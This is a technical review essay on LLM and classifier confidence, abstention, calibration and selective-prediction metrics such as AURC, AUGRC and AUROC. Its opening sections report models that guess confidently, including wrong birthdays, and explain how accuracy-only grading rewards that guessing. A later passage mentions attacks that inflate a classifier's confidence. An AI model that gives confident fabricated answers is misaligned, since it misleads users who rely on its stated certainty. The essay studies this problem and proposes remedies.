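In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The researchers argue that models keep guessing this way partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so its expected score is higher than that of abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit. Developers who choose models and training methods by these scores will tend to favour models that guess.

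*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 sequel in *Nature*, illustrates this with two OpenAI models and 4,326 factual questions:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told always to answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
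| GPT-5-mini, told always to answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the models received only the question, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it made more than three times as many errors. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer. Telling it to always answer added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, but these abstentions did not raise its accuracy.

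Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Answering improves the expected score when p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2, while one with a 70% chance has an expected score of −0.2.

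The *Nature* paper notes that giving t points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. This is Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 − t for abstaining. Stating t in the question lets developers test one model at several thresholds and check whether it abstains more as the penalty for errors rises.

### Whether the scoring changes behaviour

The *Nature* paper put the rule in the prompt for four models. The scores below are the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to t = 0.5:

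| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with agreement check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule improved every model's score. Adding the agreement check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent, improved all four models' scores further. But when the researchers graded by accuracy and did not state a rule, the same check lowered every score, in Gemini's case from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check even though it reduced errors.

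The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they were still overconfident and answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 75%, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

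These experiments changed only the prompt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training. Their models state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and the reward includes a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Damani and colleagues train a model with a reward equal to correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty. The penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and correctness. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best average reward is p², so the model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved both accuracy and calibration, while rewards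 for correctness alone often made calibration worse.

### Where the stated number comes from

A model might say "90%" because of something it computed while answering, or because people often write such numbers after similar answers. Either could produce a number that correlates with accuracy, because the text of a question often indicates how hard it is. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the model's internal activations while keeping the text the same.

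*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) did this mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for its confidence. The model processes each position using only the text up to that point, so the request could not have affected the activations at the line break.

The researchers copied these activations from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swapping activations between two high-confidence questions did not have this effect, nor did swapping them one token later. In another experiment, the researchers blocked the position that produces the number from using the question and answer directly. This changed the number in about 10% of cases, no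 more than in a control test. Blocking that position's access to the line break changed the number in up to 21% of cases. These results are strong evidence that the model had computed something about its answer before the request and used it later.

The signal stored in the activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for measures based on token probabilities. But this signal is not necessarily a better guide to errors. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, while the average log-probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.75.

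The signal might also measure how hard a question is for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests that a small part of the signal is specific to the model.

Confidence also affects whether models abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured four models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The models' earlier confidence predicted whether they abstained, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of other factors, such as the question's subject matter. Adding a "high confidence" pattern to Gemma's activations made it abstain less often. This result is weaker evidence than it seems,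 because the pattern came from comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which that preference was weak. Adding the pattern may simply have made Gemma more inclined to answer.

The written reasons are harder to trust than the number. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of a vision-language model's written reasoning and measured the effect on its stated confidence. The visual confidence barely changed in 64% to 73% of cases, or 70% to 79% after the training proposed in VL-Calibration. This fits with the Gemma experiments if the number comes mostly from an internal signal rather than the written explanation. An explanation such as "leaves hide the head" may still be true and useful, but an operator should check it against the photograph.

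A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect information the model has internally. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems but often failed to abstain on the unsolvable ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of connected components and substantially improved calibration by intervening on them. The study of small vision-language models compared both kinds of confidence on the same degraded images and concluded that internal confidence revealed errors that stated confidence did not. An operator with access to token probabilities should therefore test them as a confidence score before relying on the percentage a model states.

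## How to measure a confidence score

An engineer choosing between a softmax score, a distance, a second model's prediction and a stated percentage needs a measure that applies to all of them. For years, the fields that Jaeger and colleagues compared used different measures. Researchers who detect misclassifications usually used AUROC. Those who detect unfamiliar inputs also used AUROC, but to measure how well a score separated unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, whether or not the classifier was right. Those who estimate uncertainty used measures that reward accurate probabilities, and those who train classifiers to abstain compared error rates at a chosen coverage.

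A method could therefore be the best in its own field without ever being compared with methods from another. ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and the confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor are technically similar, yet Jaeger and colleagues were the first to compare them. The measures can also reward opposite behaviour. If a classifier mistakes a familiar kind of ape for a bear, a test of error detection rewards a low confidence score, while a test of familiarity rewards a high one.

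### Areas under the risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. To draw it, a tester sorts the predictions from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and works out the error rate among those accepted so far. AURC, the area under this curve, is the average of these error rates:

selective risk at k = errors among the k most confident predictions ÷ k

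AURC = average of the selective risk over k = 1 to n

Excess AURC, which *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) introduced, subtracts the smallest area that any ordering of the same predictions could give:

excess AURC = AURC − AURC with every correct prediction ranked above every wrong one

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) calls these two the most prevalent measures for classifiers that abstain. Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC as a replacement. It counts the same errors but always divides by the total number of predictions, n:

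generalised risk at k = errors among the k most confident predictions ÷ n

AUGRC = average of the generalised risk over k = 1 to n

AUGRC is the share of all inputs that end as silent failures, averaged over thresholds. Rankings A and B each order five predictions from most to least confident. The predictions in A are wrong, right, right, right, wrong, and those in B are right, wrong, right, wrong, right.

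| Predictions accepted | A: selective risk | B: selective risk | A: generalised risk | B: generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.497 (AURC) | 0.347 (AURC) | 0.24 (AUGRC) | 0.24 (AUGRC) |

Both rankings have an AUROC of 0.5, because a correct prediction outranks a wrong one in three of the six pairs. The best possible ordering has an AURC of 0.13, so the excess AURC is 0.367 for A and 0.217 for B. Random orderings have an average AURC of 0.4, the same as the error rate. A is therefore worse than chance by AURC and B is better, but both are exactly at chance by AUROC and AUGRC.

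### How much a confident error should count

The measures disagree because they weight errors differently. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites AURC as a sum over the errors, each with a weight that depends on its rank. For an error in place k, the weights are:

weight in AURC = (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n) ÷ n

weight in AUGRC = (n − k + 1) ÷ n²

With five predictions, the AURC weight on an error falls from 0.457 for the most confident prediction to 0.040 for the least confident, and the AUGRC weight falls from 0.20 to 0.04. The difference between the metrics grows with the number of predictions. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in the most confident one counts about 14 times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC.

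*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) defends giving more weight to high-confidence errors. These errors stay accepted as the threshold rises, so nobody reviews them. Someone who sets a strict threshold to avoid nearly all errors has good reason to care about them. The choice of weighting made little difference in the paper's tests, where AUGRC and excess AURC ranked the methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

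Traub and colleagues argue that the weighting makes AURC unsuitable for comparing methods in general. They set out five requirements:

1. The measure should reflect both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks its errors.
2. Improving one of these while the other stays the same should improve the result.
3. The part that reflects ranking should depend on how many pairs are in the wrong order, as AUROC does.
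4. The measure should work with any confidence score, including one from outside the classifier.
5. It should work with other definitions of error, such as one that gives each class equal weight.

AURC fails the second and third criteria. A and B have the same accuracy and number of misordered pairs but different AURCs. Traub and colleagues also constructed a ranking of 20 predictions that has a better AURC than another ranking despite having lower accuracy and a lower AUROC.

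In one experiment on CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers classifier was more accurate than the one using dropout sampling, and its reserve score ranked errors better, yet the dropout score had the better AURC. The cause was a handful of the Deep Gamblers classifier's 446 errors, the ones it made with the highest confidence. These images had ambiguous or incorrect labels, so the classifier may have been right about some of them. This is a serious practical objection to AURC, because a few labelling mistakes can decide a comparison.

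AUGRC meets all five requirements. For large test sets, it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × error rate²

(For the rankings of five predictions, this formula gives 0.20 instead of 0.24, but the difference disappears as the number of predictions grows.)

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six data sets by both AURC and AUGRC to see whether the choice of measure matters in practice. The top three differed between the measures on five of the six. When they resampled the test images 500 times, each measure's ranking stayed fairly stable, so chance does not explain the differences. On CIFAR-10, the Deep Gamblers reserve moved from eighth place under AURC to third under AUGRC. But on each of the six original test sets, the same score came first under both measures. The choice of measure would therefore not have affected a team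 that only wanted the best score, but it could have changed whether a researcher concluded that a method beat most existing ones.

Both areas also include thresholds that no operator would use. AURC weights the error rate at 1% coverage as heavily as the error rate at 90%. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring the area only over the levels of coverage that an application allows. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes how a method that performs better at 50% to 70% coverage can have the better area but be the worse choice at 80%. A hospital that plans to review one scan in five should compare error rates at 80% coverage. Researchers who do not know where their method will be used can report both areas, as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does.

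Neither area, in its usual form, distinguishes a missed tumour from an unnecessary second scan. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical AURCs even though one is more confident in its serious errors and the other in its minor ones. AURC and a measure based on the severity of errors can rank two systems in opposite orders. AUGRC has the same weakness if every error counts as 1, but a tester can replace the 1 with a value for the severity of each error.

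### How a worse classifier can get a better result

AUROC does not weight confident errors heavily, but it also does not measure how many errors the classifier makes. This is a problem when a method changes the classifier as well as the score, as training with a new loss often does.

Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 images, and its confidence score has an AUROC of 0.80. A new training method makes it fail on ten more images but gives those ten the lowest scores of all. The old errors still rank below 80% of the remaining correct answers on average, and the new ones rank below all of them, so the AUROC rises to 0.90 although the error rate has doubled. AUGRC, for which higher is worse, rises from 0.023 to 0.036.

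Jaeger and colleagues point out a similar problem with average precision, which Hendrycks and Gimpel used alongside AUROC. When errors are the cases to find, average precision is typically highest at the start of training, when the network makes the most mistakes.

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, prefer AUROC because it separates a score's ability to find errors from the classifier's accuracy, which is the same reason Jaeger and colleagues distrust it. An ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network, so its risk-coverage curve may be lower even if its score is no better at finding errors, and a researcher could wrongly credit the score for the improvement.

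The formula for AUGRC resolves much of this disagreement. If two scores rank the same predictions, accuracy is the same for both, so AUGRC and AUROC always put the two scores in the same order. If a method changes the predictions, the tester should report accuracy and AUROC separately to show where a gain came from, and use AUGRC to compare whole systems.

Excess AURC was meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but it does so only partly. For a classifier with accuracy a, random confidence scores give an excess AURC of about −a × ln(a). That is 0.049 for a classifier that is right 95% of the time and 0.179 for one that is right 80% of the time, although the scores are equally useless. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) therefore reports a relative AURC alongside a random baseline.

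Calibration error depends on the values of the confidence scores, while AUROC depends only on their order. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that give the same 10,000 answers, half of them right. The first model's scores are the true chances of being right, which range from 0 to 1. The second model's scores are the same scores compressed into the range from 0.9 to 1.0, with their order unchanged. The calibration error is 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, but both have an AUROC of 0.82.

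The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, both combine the two questions in one number. A method can improve either measure through better calibration alone. Both require class probabilities, so they cannot evaluate confidence scores such as a distance to the training data or a second model's prediction that the classifier is wrong.

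### The gap to a perfect ordering

A measure can show that one score is better than another without showing why either falls short. Rabanser and Papernot study the causes by comparing a system with a perfect ordering of its own predictions. If the classifier is right on a share a of all inputs, the perfect ordering gives

ideal accuracy = 1 if coverage is at most a, and a ÷ coverage otherwise

gap = ideal accuracy − actual accuracy on the accepted inputs

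In the first section's example of ten predictions, one of the eight accepted at 80% coverage was wrong. The accuracy was therefore 0.875, which is 0.125 below the ideal of 1. The excess AURC is this gap averaged over all levels of coverage.

Rabanser and Papernot's bound has five terms:

gap ≤ label noise + limited capacity + ranking error + finite-sample error + shift and imperfect training

- Label noise is the average chance that even the best possible answer is wrong, among the accepted inputs.
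- Limited capacity is how far the classifier's chance of being right falls short of the best possible answer's, averaged over the accepted inputs.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the accepted inputs with an equal number on which the classifier is most likely to be right.
- Finite-sample error is a constant times √(log(1/δ) ÷ n), where n is the number of test examples and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. Four times as many examples halve it.
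- The last term covers differences between training and use, and training that stops short of the best weights.

The paper's formula for limited capacity does not quite match its description. With two classes, the formula gives zero for a classifier that always predicts class 1, even if that prediction is usually wrong. The bound can then fail. The definition above avoids this problem.

The terms also overlap, so they do not divide the gap into separate shares. Suppose a classifier always gives the best possible answer, which is certain to be right on half its inputs and has an 80% chance of being right on the other half. With a bad confidence score, the classifier accepts only the second half. The overall accuracy is 90%, so the ideal accuracy at 50% coverage is 1, and the gap is 0.2. The label noise among the accepted inputs and the ranking error are both 0.2, so each is as large as the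 whole gap. A better score would close the gap by making the classifier accept the other half instead. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact and that it is difficult to assign a gap to a single cause.

The experiments changed one cause at a time. The label-noise experiments increased the random scatter in two crescent-shaped groups of points until the groups overlapped, and separately tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on the images whose labels people disagreed about most. In both cases, accuracy fell at every level of coverage. The capacity experiments compared a simple linear classifier with a small neural network on the crescents, and three networks of increasing size on photographs. The more flexible models came closer to the ideal.

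The comparison in which ensembles beat temperature scaling isolates ranking error because the network design stayed the same. A direct test of whether the softmax score missed usable information used a second network, trained to predict errors from the classifier's feature vectors. The second network's advantage over the softmax score grew substantially during training on CIFAR-100 but hardly changed on CIFAR-10.

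The tests for shift used 15 kinds of image damage at 5 levels of severity, and tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data. The gap grew as the damage became more severe. There was no separate experiment on sample size.

Their language model results need more caution, because the larger model made fewer errors but was no better at ranking them. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a version of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters was 59.6% accurate and had an excess AURC of 0.107. A version with 12 billion was 74.5% accurate and had an excess AURC of 0.082. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduced the gap, but random scores would also have a lower excess AURC at the higher accuracy, about 0.22 compared with 0.31. The smaller model's excess AURC was 35% of what random scores would give, and the larger model's was 37%.

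For a designer, the bound works best as a list of causes to check. Rabanser and Papernot suggest remedies for each, most of which come with a practical test:

| Possible cause | How to check | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Have several people label the same inputs | Correct the labels, or use a training loss that tolerates noise |
| Limited capacity | See whether a larger network reduces the gap | Use a larger network, or train on a larger one's outputs |
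| Ranking error | See whether a second model predicts errors better than the score | Use an ensemble or a score based on features |
| Finite samples | Resample the validation data and see how far the threshold moves | Collect more validation data |
| Distribution shift | Compare feature vectors from training and use | Adapt the network, or reweight the training data |

### What a fair test needs

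A tester should decide what the score is for before choosing a measure. If the purpose is to catch a classifier's errors, Jaeger and colleagues argue, the test should judge the score against those errors, not against a label such as "unfamiliar". A method should lose credit for rejecting a blurred image of an ape that the classifier recognises correctly. For tests on unseen classes, they propose leaving out the classifier's errors on familiar inputs, so that flagging them doesn't affect a method's result.

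Testing a new confidence score requires a strong baseline, usually the top softmax score from a well-trained network. Giving the new method a better classifier or more tuning data than the baseline would make its confidence scores look better than they are.

The threshold must be chosen on separate data, because one chosen on the test images can fit the particular errors the classifier makes on them. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used separate CIFAR-10 images for each step: 45,000 to train the network, 2,000 to decide which stage of training to keep, 1,000 to measure typical features, 1,000 to fit combined scores and propose thresholds, and another 1,000 to check the thresholds. Gogulapati used the 10,000 test images only after these steps. The error limits accounted for all 315 planned combinations of score, threshold and sample size.

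With a target error rate of 5%, a threshold on the entropy of the softmax output accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the network misclassified 2.05% of those. Gogulapati distinguishes between the target, the upper limit calculated from the validation images, and the error rate observed in the test. The guarantee comes from the upper limit, since a low observed rate could be luck. Here the observed rate was well below the target because the limit was deliberately cautious. Gogulapati tested one network from one training run and used no shifted images, so the results don't show how well the threshold works when conditions change.

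Herzog and colleagues compared 16 confidence scores under real changes over time. They gave malware detectors 157,012 Android apps from 2022 to 2024, in order of release, and compared the scores over the last 30 months. At the start of each month, they set a threshold that would have sent an average of 400 apps a month to analysts over the previous six months. They used only past scores to set it, because an operator would not yet have labels for most of the apps.

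F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of malware alarms that are correct. The detector with the highest F1 never had the confidence score with the lowest excess AURC. Abstaining also lowered F1 on the accepted apps for most detectors. This doesn't necessarily mean the error rate rose, because F1 does not count harmless apps that a detector correctly lets through. Abstaining on borderline malware can remove errors and still lower F1 by removing too many correct detections.

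One score in the comparison came from CADE, which measures how far an app is from the centre of its class and flags apps that are far away. But its errors clustered at distances typical of the training data, so the system would accept them without review.

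## Whether separate monitors beat the classifier's own score

For their FD-Shifts benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six image collections: wildlife photographs, tissue slides, everyday objects, house-number digits (SVHN), and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested the classifiers on new images of the same sort, changed images of familiar classes, and images of unseen classes. The changed images included tissue from another hospital, kinds of object that belonged to familiar classes but were missing from training, and photographs with 15 types of damage at five levels of severity.

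The benchmark covered the top softmax score, other functions of the logits, and dropout sampling with 50 runs per image. It also included the Deep Gamblers reserve, the confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor, the Mahalanobis distance, and ConfidNet, which estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class. The classifiers were either convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, or a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

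The main measure was AURC, the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. The table gives some of the results, multiplied by 1,000, so lower is better:

| Test images | Convolutional: softmax | Convolutional: ConfidNet | Transformer: softmax | Transformer: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wildlife | 62.3 | 143 | 86.1 | 188 |
| Tissue from another hospital | 143 | 132 | 62.5 | 95.1 |
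| Damaged CIFAR-10 photographs | 93.0 | 88.8 | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| Wildlife classifier, unseen animals | 217 | 214 | 267 | 360 |
| Digit classifier, unseen digits | 132 | 132 | 147 | 124 |
| Digit classifier, CIFAR-10 photographs | 55.1 | 55.4 | 52.7 | 48.8 |

On familiar wildlife, an average of 14.3% of the answers accepted with ConfidNet were wrong, compared with 6.2% for the top softmax score. ConfidNet did better than the softmax score on tissue from another hospital, as did the Mahalanobis distance when a digit classifier received photographs of animals and vehicles. But no method beat the two softmax baselines, the plain top score and the same score averaged over dropout runs, across the whole range of failures. One or the other was best or close to best on all the familiar test sets and under every kind of change except unseen classes.

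ConfidNet's designers reported that it was better than dropout sampling at ranking errors below correct predictions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as measured by AUROC. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this but also found that dropout sampling made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100, dropout sampling had an AURC of 67.0 and ConfidNet 72.7. Lower is better, so dropout sampling let fewer errors through overall despite ranking them less well.

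The results for Deep Gamblers fit Leo Feng and colleagues' finding about learned selection scores. On familiar wildlife images, the method's reserve score had an AURC of 101 (lower is better), while the softmax score from the same kind of training, averaged over dropout runs, had an AURC of 54.8.

### A rounding error in the baseline

Some published comparisons may have underrated the softmax score because of rounding. Networks usually work with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. If the largest logit is more than about 17 above the rest, the top softmax score rounds to exactly 1. An input with a gap of 18 then ties with one with a gap of 30, although the second should rank higher.

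Jaeger and colleagues noticed the rounding problem after they stored logits as 16-bit numbers to save disk space and the baseline got worse. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer was 98.8% accurate and so confident that even 32-bit rounding affected 82% of its predictions. The AUROC for finding errors was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit and 0.693 with 16-bit. A rival method could therefore have appeared nine points better than the standard 32-bit baseline without using any new information.

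The convolutional network was less confident, and its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.937 at both 32 and 64 bits. An engineer can avoid the error by converting the logits to 64-bit numbers before the softmax, as FD-Shifts did, or by dividing them by a temperature. A temperature of 2 reduces logit gaps of 18 and 30 to 9 and 15, which give different softmax scores at 32 bits.

### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets (colon tissue, kidney cells, abdominal scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina) and reached a similar conclusion. They tested error detection only on the kinds of images the classifiers were built for. They trained every classifier with dropout, even when its confidence score did not use it, so that a benefit of dropout training would not be mistaken for a benefit of the score.

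No score consistently beat the softmax baseline, and repeating most of the comparison with two other network designs gave the same result. The Trust Score, which compares distances to the predicted class and the nearest other class, did well on some datasets but much worse than softmax on kidney cells and chest X-rays. The classes' feature vectors overlapped more there, so the nearest examples were less reliable guides to the correct class.

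Ensembles of three networks raised accuracy on kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2%, but they were not consistently better at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be wrong. Rabanser and Papernot had found a clear benefit from ensembles of five. Part of the disagreement may come from the measures, because Rabanser and Papernot's ranking gap, unlike AUROC, tends to shrink as a classifier becomes more accurate.

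Although the softmax baseline performed best, it is not good enough for use in a hospital. The scores detected errors much better than chance, with AUROCs above 0.75 on every dataset. But when the threshold was set to flag 20% of correct predictions, they still missed a very high share of errors on most datasets.

### Strange inputs and wrong answers

A familiarity test can make a system worse by rejecting a blurred ape that the classifier recognises and accepting an ordinary ape that it mistakes for a bear. The usual benchmark for unfamiliar inputs can even reward this behaviour, as Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain. Suppose a classifier receives four apes and two meerkats, and gets one of the apes wrong. Two scores rank the six images from most to least trustworthy:

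| Score | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | right | right | right | meerkat | meerkat | wrong |
| Familiarity | right | wrong | right | right | meerkat | meerkat |

The familiarity score separates apes from meerkats perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, while softmax gets 0.75 because it ranks the misclassified ape last. But a system that abstains when it is likely to be wrong should reject that ape too. At separating the three right answers from everything else, softmax has an AUROC of 1 and the familiarity score has 0.78.

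Xia and Bouganis found this pattern with the energy score, which is calculated from the logits. They tested a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using nature photographs as the unfamiliar images. The energy score was better than softmax at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, but only because it moved the misclassified familiar images closer to the correctly classified ones. It was no better at separating correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones, and it was worse at separating correctly classified images from misclassified ones.

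### When a second signal can help

A weak score may still be useful alongside softmax if it contains different information. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, give a condition for when it does not. Take all the images for which a classifier computes the same logits. If the second signal is no different, on average or in its spread, for the images it gets right and those it gets wrong, then

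chance of being right, given logits and signal = chance of being right, given logits alone

No combination of the two can then beat the best possible score based on the logits. The top softmax score may not be the best one, so a combination may also improve on it by making better use of the logits.

Kalita and Singh tested a popular kind of check, which alters an image slightly and sees whether the prediction changes. They used six mild alterations, including a two-degree rotation and a slight brightness change. The check's score combined the share of alterations that left the prediction the same with the average change in confidence. Over 16 combinations of convolutional network and data set, its AUROC for finding errors was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the classifier's own softmax score, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

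The margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits, explains this. Altering an image changes the prediction only if it moves the logits far enough to close that gap, so predictions with small margins change most often, and softmax already gives those low scores. Among images with similar margins, the distance the logits moved predicted errors with an AUROC of just 0.515. Averaging the softmax score over altered copies was more useful, raising the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which agrees with the gains Bahat and Shakhnarovich had found.

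The check did add information when something had corrupted the confidence score. It separated images that an attacker had altered to cause errors from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax reached only 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack made the network more confident. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but then far fewer attacks succeeded.

Combining two signals poorly can also make error detection worse. Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine the top softmax score, the softmax entropy and an image's distance from the average of its predicted class. Adding the distance lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.924 to 0.881 and raised the number of errors among the 5,000 most trusted predictions from 8 to 34.

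Errors did lie further from the class average, so the distance was somewhat informative. Gogulapati suggests that most softmax scores were crowded near 1, where tiny differences still helped to rank predictions, and that noise in the distance disrupted that ranking. The regression also had only 76 errors to learn from. Because this was one training run with a very simple distance, the result is a reason to combine measures carefully, but it doesn't show that every combination would fail.

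### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), which combines the softmax score with a second signal but leaves the softmax ranking mostly unchanged unless the second signal is extreme. The second signal is meant to catch unfamiliar images. It can be the sum of the absolute values in the feature vector, or the residual that ViM uses, which measures the part of the vector outside the main directions of the training data. Xia and Bouganis did not expect either to separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar classes.

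With their standard settings, the combination is

doubt = (1 − top softmax score) × (1 + exp(−(z + 3)))

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the second signal exceeds its average on familiar images, with the sign chosen so that unfamiliar images have low values. The system rejects the images with the most doubt. When z is 0, the second factor is 1.05 and has little effect. It rises to 2 when z is −3 and to 21 when z is −6.

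An image with a top softmax score of 0.95 has a doubt of 0.05 if its second signal is average. If the signal is six standard deviations low, the doubt rises to 1.05, and the system rejects the image before an ordinary one with a softmax score of 0.60, whose doubt is 0.42. The weakness of multiplication is that an equally strange image with a softmax score of 0.9999 has a doubt of only 0.002, so the system still accepts it.

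In the original experiments, on convolutional networks, SIRC consistently matched or beat the top softmax score across many sets of unfamiliar images. It did less well in later tests by Shin and Kim, who tried the residual version on altered images of familiar classes. Its AUROC was at least as high as that of softmax in only 215 of 385 conditions, and was 0.039 lower in the worst case. However, these tests included no unseen classes, which SIRC's second signal is meant to detect.

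### Two thresholds

An engineer can also leave the two scores separate and give each its own threshold. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, published in March 2026, the system accepts a prediction only if the image looks familiar enough and the top softmax score is high enough. Li and colleagues proposed two measures for such systems. DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring) uses

precision = right answers accepted ÷ all inputs accepted

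recall = right answers accepted ÷ all familiar inputs

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and reports the F1 of the best pair of thresholds. DS-AURC finds the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each level of coverage, then averages these risks. An accepted unfamiliar image counts as an error, and coverage here means the share of familiar images accepted.

Neither measure can make two thresholds look worse than one, because a pair can always include a threshold that accepts everything. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than its existence. The table gives the AURC for softmax alone and the DS-AURC for the most successful second score, both multiplied by 1,000. Each near or far column should be compared only with its partner, because the risk also depends on how many unfamiliar images a test contains:

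| Classifier | Near: softmax | Near: best pair | Far: softmax | Far: best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | 203 | 196 | 368 | 313 |
| DeiT-B on ImageNet | 241 | 226 | 98 | 77 |
| DINOv3 on ImageNet | 168 | 146 | 48 | 39 |

For the first two classifiers, the second score reduced the risk by 15% to 21% on far unfamiliar images but only 3% to 6% on near ones. The results for DINOv3, a large pretrained transformer, are more encouraging: the risk fell by 13% on near images and 18% on far ones. These figures are still optimistic because they use the best second score and the best thresholds for the test images.

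In one experiment, researchers chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested the system on handwritten digits instead. The F1 was 26.0% with two thresholds and 24.9% with the better single one. The best two thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9%, so not knowing what the unfamiliar images would look like lowered the F1 by about six points, while having a second threshold raised it by about one.

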